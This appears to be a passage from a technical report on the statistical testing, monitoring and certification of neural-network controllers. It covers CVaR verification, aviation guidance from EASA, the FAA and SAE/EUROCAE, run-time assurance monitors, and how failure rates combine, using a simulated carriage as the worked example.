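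*Distributionally Robust Safety Verification of Neural Networks via Worst-Case CVaR* (Kishida, 2025) applies this idea to neural networks, using conditional value-at-risk, the average over the worst cases. For the carriage, the largest 5% of starting errors average 1.03 m if the errors are normally distributed. Over all distributions with the same mean and standard deviation, that average can reach 2.18 m, beyond the boundary of failure. For the largest 6%, it can reach 1.98 m, just short of the boundary, so whether the carriage is judged safe depends on how large a tail the engineer chooses.

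A network's output is harder to bound than a starting position. Kishida uses quadratic inequalities to bound the behaviour of the network's units, so a standard optimisation program can check the requirement for every distribution in the family at once. In the closed-loop example, this gives an ellipse that bounds the state of a linear plant one step later, in this average sense.

The method assumes that the mean and the covariances, which describe how the inputs spread and vary together, are the same in service as in the calculation. If the carriage's spread increases from 0.5 to 0.7 m, the worst-case failure probability rises from 5.7% to 10.7%. Kishida recommends allowing for uncertainty in the mean and covariances when choosing the size of the tail, and checking the result on held-out data.

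Staged deployment, in which a company releases new software to a few machines first, limits the harm from a fault that the tests missed, but it may not reveal the fault. Suppose a fleet of cars meets 3,000 school buses a week, and a new release makes the cars fail once in 1,000 encounters on average. If 5% of the cars run the release for a week, they meet 150 buses and have a 14% chance of at least one failure. Reaching a 95% chance would take 20 weeks. The early stages also need to include the conditions that come later, because a release tested during the summer holidays, for example, will meet few school buses.

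After release, engineers can monitor the inputs as well as the failures. If the spread of the carriage's starting errors rises from 0.50 to 0.55 m, they can usually detect the change from about 400 recorded starts, whereas they need 26,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing a failure. Monitoring inputs works only for quantities that the machine records. Watching for failures can also reveal changes in unrecorded quantities, but somebody has to recognise each failure and decide how many are too many.

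Austin's school district asked Waymo to stop driving during the hours when its buses run, and Waymo refused. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman asks what criteria should determine whether a company keeps operating after its cars are proven to break a traffic rule. One option is to set a threshold in advance. Suppose the company considers one violation in 10,000 encounters acceptable and its cars meet 3,000 school buses a week. If the cars met that standard, a rule to stop after two violations in the same week would cause a false alarm about twice a year. At Austin's rate of 1.5 violations a week, the rule would have a 44% chance of stopping the cars in any given week.

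## How should the results be read, and what do regulators accept?

A rule for taking cars out of service works only if the people applying it read the test results correctly. Each kind of result supports a fairly narrow claim, but people often think it supports a broader one.

| Result | Claim it supports | Conditions | Claim it doesn't support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity index | This input accounts for a certain share of the variation in the output, or in the failures | The analyst states the input distribution and allows for inputs that vary together | The controller responds correctly to this input |
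| Clean sweep | The controller passes at every setting tested | The simulator is repeatable and the scoring recognises failures | The controller also passes between the settings, or rarely fails in service |
| Clean run of n tests | The failure probability is below 3/n, with 95% confidence | Independent runs from the operating distribution, an unchanged controller, and a value of n fixed in advance | The controller has no fault |
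| Rare-event estimate | Failures of the kinds that the sampler reached occur about this often | Correct weights, and a simulator that matches the machine | All failures together occur about this often |
| Coverage score | The tests include this share of the listed items | The tester states the list and the width of the bins | Testing is complete |

Two correct results can appear to conflict. The carriage will probably pass 10,000 runs drawn from service conditions, but fails two of the 13 runs in the closed-loop sweep. A useful report gives both results, with enough detail for someone else to repeat the tests.

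### A model report for the carriage

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Controller | Seven-unit network, version 1, weights frozen before testing |
| Plant | Simulated carriage with exact sensors and no delay |
| Operating distribution | Starting error: normal, mean 0, standard deviation 0.5 m. Wind: mean 0, standard deviation 0.1 m/s |
| Definition of failure | The carriage is more than 0.1 m from its target after 30 seconds |
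| Runs from service conditions | 10,000, a number fixed in advance; no failures |
| Interval from those runs | 0 to 1 failure in 3,300 runs (95%, one-sided) |
| Ranges swept | Starts from −3 to 3 m at intervals of 0.5 m, without wind; failures at 2.5 and 3.0 m |
| Searches made | Five runs placed the boundary of failure between 2.016 and 2.031 m; 460 weighted runs around 2 m gave 26 failures per million (95% interval 21 to 31) |
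| Conditions left untested | Sensor faults, late commands, wind that changes during a run, a different spread of starting errors, the real carriage |

A press release could truthfully describe these tests as "10,000 simulated runs without a failure" and not mention that the carriage gets stuck whenever it starts far enough to the right.

The estimate of 26 in a million assumes there are no failures in places the sampler rarely reached. The sweep gives some support for this, because the runs from −2.5 and −3.0 m both succeeded, and a mirror-image defect on the left would have trapped them. The estimate also depends on the spread of starting errors, so operators should keep measuring that spread in service.

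At a thousand runs a day, 26 failures per million runs means one stuck carriage about every 39 days. Whether that is acceptable depends on what a stuck carriage does to the people and machines around it.

### A ceiling on how much harm a network may do

Aviation engineers begin with a functional hazard assessment, in which they work out what would happen if each function of the aircraft failed. They then assign development levels, from A for parts whose errors could cause a catastrophe to E for parts with no effect on safety. The higher the level, the more evidence the developer has to produce.

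SAE International and EUROCAE, which writes standards for aviation equipment in Europe, are preparing a joint guideline for systems that contain machine learning. Their *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) presents a draft to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Developers may use the guideline only for parts at level C or below, and only for models that learn from examples with known answers and stop learning before they enter service.

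Level C is for failures with major but not catastrophic effects, such as a significant increase in the crew's workload. On airliners, such failures should occur no more than about once in 100,000 flight hours. Demonstrating that rate takes 300,000 hours of testing without a failure, by the rule of three, which 100 simulators running in real time could complete in about four months. The requirement for catastrophic failures would take 3 billion hours. SAE International and EUROCAE justify the Level C ceiling as protection against the uncertainties of a new technology, but it also keeps the required reliability at a level that testing can plausibly demonstrate.

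Below the ceiling, the draft relies heavily on statistics. Under its "performance-based approach", a model is safe if it performs above set thresholds and its errors stay within accepted limits. However, the draft treats a deployed model as software, which is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified, rather than as a part like a valve, which wears out at a known rate. An engineer who wants to enter "26 failures in a million" for a network in the aircraft's safety calculation would therefore probably have to argue for it separately.

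The draft excludes the F-15 networks because they learn in flight, and Oksanen's steering network because it was trained by reinforcement learning. A second issue of the guideline is meant to cover reinforcement learning. Progress has been slow. The two organisations set up their joint committee in 2019, and the first SAE ballot on a draft drew about 1,800 comments. In August 2025, the committee aimed to publish the guideline in June 2026, but in late October 2026 the working group's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still listed it as a draft, with a new target of 31 December. A separate report on what reinforcement learning would require has a target of June 2027.

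### EASA's guidance and proposed rules

The European Union's aviation safety agency told a conference of Asian and Pacific authorities in September that the amount of evidence should match the safety risk and how much people rely on the system (EASA, 2026). It expects applicants to show that the system works within a declared operating domain, that the data represent this domain, and that performance holds up under disturbances. Applicants should also connect these results to the aircraft's safety assessment.

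EASA's paper suggests that authorities ask whether the evidence covers normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions, but it does not specify a number of runs or a confidence level. Passing tests drawn from service conditions would cover mainly the normal ones, so an applicant would also need sweeps and searches. EASA also asks how the operator will detect declining performance and changes in the data after deployment, and whether the role given to people is realistic. It warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough by itself.

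The detailed rules are still proposals. On 10 November 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, which proposes specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. According to Unmanned Airspace, it covers AI that assists people or works in a team with them, and leaves reinforcement learning for later. EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply this general framework to each area of aviation. At the end of May, EASA's *Notices of Proposed Amendment (NPAs)* listed only one proposal from 2026, on aerodromes.

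EASA's guidance, the Concept Paper, covers more than its proposed rules do. The second issue, from March 2024, covers assistance and teamwork. The draft third issue, which EASA (2026) opened for comments until 12 August, adds reinforcement learning and "advanced automation", in which the human user may be absent during the operation.

EASA managed a two-year study called MLEAP to find methods that would satisfy the guidance. Airbus Protect, the French metrology laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis carried it out. EASA's *Artificial Intelligence* lists the final report's subjects as representative data, guarantees of generalisation, and robustness. The *MLEAP Final Report* describes an assurance process with separate objectives for the learned component and for the system around it.

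A model generalises if it performs about as well on new data as on the data used to build it. Statistical guarantees of generalisation normally assume that both sets of data come from the same distribution. Closed-loop control can break this assumption, as it did in the flow experiment by Cavallazzi and colleagues. A guarantee for a controller would have to use each complete closed-loop run, rather than each recorded command, as one data point.

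The first approvals are likely to be for systems that don't control the aircraft. *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications* (Dubois) lists runway overrun warnings as the likely first application, followed by the detection of other traffic.

### The FAA and the ISO standards

In 1994, the FAA published a handbook chapter on artificial intelligence that dealt mainly with expert systems, programs that apply written rules. By 2016, it was concerned with software that changes its behaviour in service. *Verification of Adaptive Systems* (Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues, 2016) explains that such software didn't fit the existing safety assurance process, which assumes that engineers can specify, predict and verify correct behaviour before operation begins. In this study, which was done for the FAA but is not FAA policy, NASA surveyed the technology, and engineers at Honeywell then went through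 the objectives of the DO-178C software guidelines one by one for an example adaptive controller. They concluded that software checks might not be enough and proposed additional objectives for the system as a whole.

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) separates "learned" systems, which stay fixed in service, from "learning" systems, which continue to change. It favours introducing AI gradually, starting where the risk is low. The roadmap is a plan of work and doesn't set a test for applicants to pass. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* describes the FAA and EASA as still developing their guidance. High accuracy won't be enough, because developers also have to establish a model's limits and show that those limits don't create an unacceptable risk.

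The ISO/IEC 24029 standards on the robustness of neural networks are not specific to aviation. Part 2 covers formal methods, which use proof, and the draft Part 3 covers statistical methods. Part 3 extends the assessment over seven stages of a system's life, from the first idea to retirement. It defines stability as the ability to produce an unchanged output when the input is disturbed in specified ways.

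This definition suits an image classifier better than a controller. The carriage's command, for example, has to change with the wind. Engineers who apply the standard to a controller should either state how much the command may change or measure the stability of the run's outcome.

### A monitor and a simpler backup

A network can be used in a more dangerous function if another part of the system prevents its failures from doing serious harm. ASTM International's standard practice F3269 describes such an arrangement, called run-time assurance. A monitor compares the machine's state with set limits. When the machine approaches a limit, a switch transfers control from the network to a simpler backup controller. Engineers then need strong evidence that the monitor, switch and backup work, but they can analyse all three by conventional methods.

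Suppose the carriage has the backup controller

u = −0.2e − w.

It moves the carriage at less than half the normal speed, but has no spike and the error always shrinks. The remaining problem is deciding when to switch.

A monitor that checks the direction of the command would miss about 66% of the failures in service. It switches to the backup if the command, after allowing for wind, points away from the target, but a carriage that starts beyond 2.074 m receives commands towards the target all the way to its wrong resting place.

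A timer works better. A defect-free controller brings the carriage from 3 m to within 0.1 m of the target in 6.8 seconds, so the monitor can switch to the backup if the carriage is still more than 0.1 m away after 10 seconds. The backup then needs about 15 seconds to bring a stuck carriage within 0.1 m, so the run meets its 30-second requirement even though the network still has its defects.

An aircraft near the ground can't wait ten seconds. The monitor has to switch to the backup while it can still recover the aircraft, and engineers can calculate that limit with the reachability methods used for collision avoidance. Setting the limit earlier makes recovery easier but causes more unnecessary switches.

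Even a simple monitor needs careful programming. The network in the F-15 model that Thompson and colleagues studied sometimes produced an undefined number. In standard computer arithmetic, the check "output is above the limit" is false for an undefined number, so a monitor that switches only when this check is true would let the number through. The monitor should instead check whether the output is within its limits, and switch if that is false.

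### NASA's confidence tool

A monitor can also use an estimate of how uncertain the network's output is. Gupta and Schumann's *A Tool for Verification and Validation of Neural Network Based Adaptive Controllers* describes a tool that NASA developed for the F-15 networks. It computes a band around the network's correction signal that should contain the correct value with 95% probability. Engineers can use it in tests before flight or as a monitor during flight.

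The tool uses Bayesian statistics. It treats the weights as uncertain, and the training data reduce this uncertainty. In the usual textbook form, the variance of the prediction is

σ² = σ²_noise + gᵀA⁻¹g,

where σ²_noise is the variance of the random errors in the data, g lists the slopes of the output with respect to each weight, and the matrix A measures how firmly the data determine the weights. If the errors follow a normal distribution, which Gupta and Schumann assume, the 95% band extends 1.96σ on each side of the output. The second term is large when the current output depends on weights that the data have hardly determined.

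Gupta and Schumann show three simulated runs. With an undamaged aircraft, the correction was small, and confidence fell briefly while the network adapted. In the other two runs, a control surface jammed at different angles, and both the correction and the band became much larger. One of these runs was close to the limit of stability, and its output had large oscillations and a very wide band.

Gupta, Guenther and colleagues simulated a failure of the canards, small control surfaces in front of the wings, at 20,000 feet and three-quarters of the speed of sound. The band was narrow before the failure, widened after it, and narrowed again as the network learned to compensate.

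These runs show that the band responds sensibly to damage, but not that it contains the correct value 95% of the time. To check that, engineers would have to count how often it does so over many runs. A narrow band can also surround a wrong answer. Suppose the carriage's spike came from 100 training examples near 2.05 m, all with the same wrong command of +0.975 m/s plus a random error of 0.1 m/s. The band there would be about ±0.2 m/s around the wrong command, but the correct command, −1.025 m/s, is 2 m/s away. The tool measures how well the data determine the output, so it can't detect a consistent mistake in the data.

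### Multiplying the failure rates

Monitors are attractive partly because of a simple multiplication. Suppose a network fails dangerously at most once in 1,000 hours, and a monitor misses at most one failure in 1,000. If the two are independent, dangerous failures that nobody stops occur at most

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1 in a million hours.

Demonstrating this figure by testing the whole system would take 3 million hours without a failure. If the parts are tested separately, the network must run for 3,000 hours without a failure and the monitor must catch all of 3,000 deliberate faults. Each test gives a limit with 95% confidence, so both limits hold with at least 90% confidence.

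This calculation assumes that the backup always works and that unnecessary switches do no harm. Let λ be the network's failure rate, m the monitor's miss rate, f the rate of false alarms and b the chance that a switch to the backup goes wrong. The rate for the system is then

λm + [λ(1 − m) + f]b.

If one switch in 1,000 goes wrong and the monitor raises a false alarm every 100 hours, this system fails 12 times per million hours. False alarms cause 10 of those failures, so a more sensitive monitor could make this system less safe.

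Shared causes of failure undermine the calculation even more. For example, if the carriage's position sensor freezes at zero, the network counteracts the wind but otherwise leaves the carriage where it is. A monitor that uses the same sensor registers the carriage as on target and does nothing. The backup would not help, because it would also read an error of zero.

The next table leaves out the backup and false alarms. It shows what happens when the cause of some network failures also disables the monitor. The monitor still misses one in 1,000 of the other failures.

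| Network failures with a shared cause | Network failures missed | Unstopped failures per million hours |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 1 |
| 1% | 1.1% | 11 |
| 10% | 10.1% | 101 |

The 3,000 deliberate faults might not include any with a shared cause, because testers usually disturb the network and leave the monitor's sensor alone. To show that no more than 1% of the network's real failures get past the monitor, testers would need to see it catch about 300 of them without missing any. At one failure per 1,000 hours, that would take 300,000 hours. Engineers therefore have to examine the design for shared sensors, power supplies and software, and separate them where they can. He and Schumann propose switching between two taxiing networks, but both would still rely on images of the runway, so an afternoon shadow could mislead both.

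The monitor and the network can fail together even if they share no parts. Suppose fog is present for 1% of operating hours, and the monitor misses 10% of failures in fog but none in clear air. Averaged over operating hours, its miss rate is 0.1%, the same as before. But if half of the network's failures occur in fog, the monitor misses 5% of all failures, and the system has 50 unstopped failures per million hours instead of one. The miss rate in the multiplication must therefore be averaged over the network's failures, not over operating hours. Importance sampling can supply many such failures, provided the simulator includes fog.
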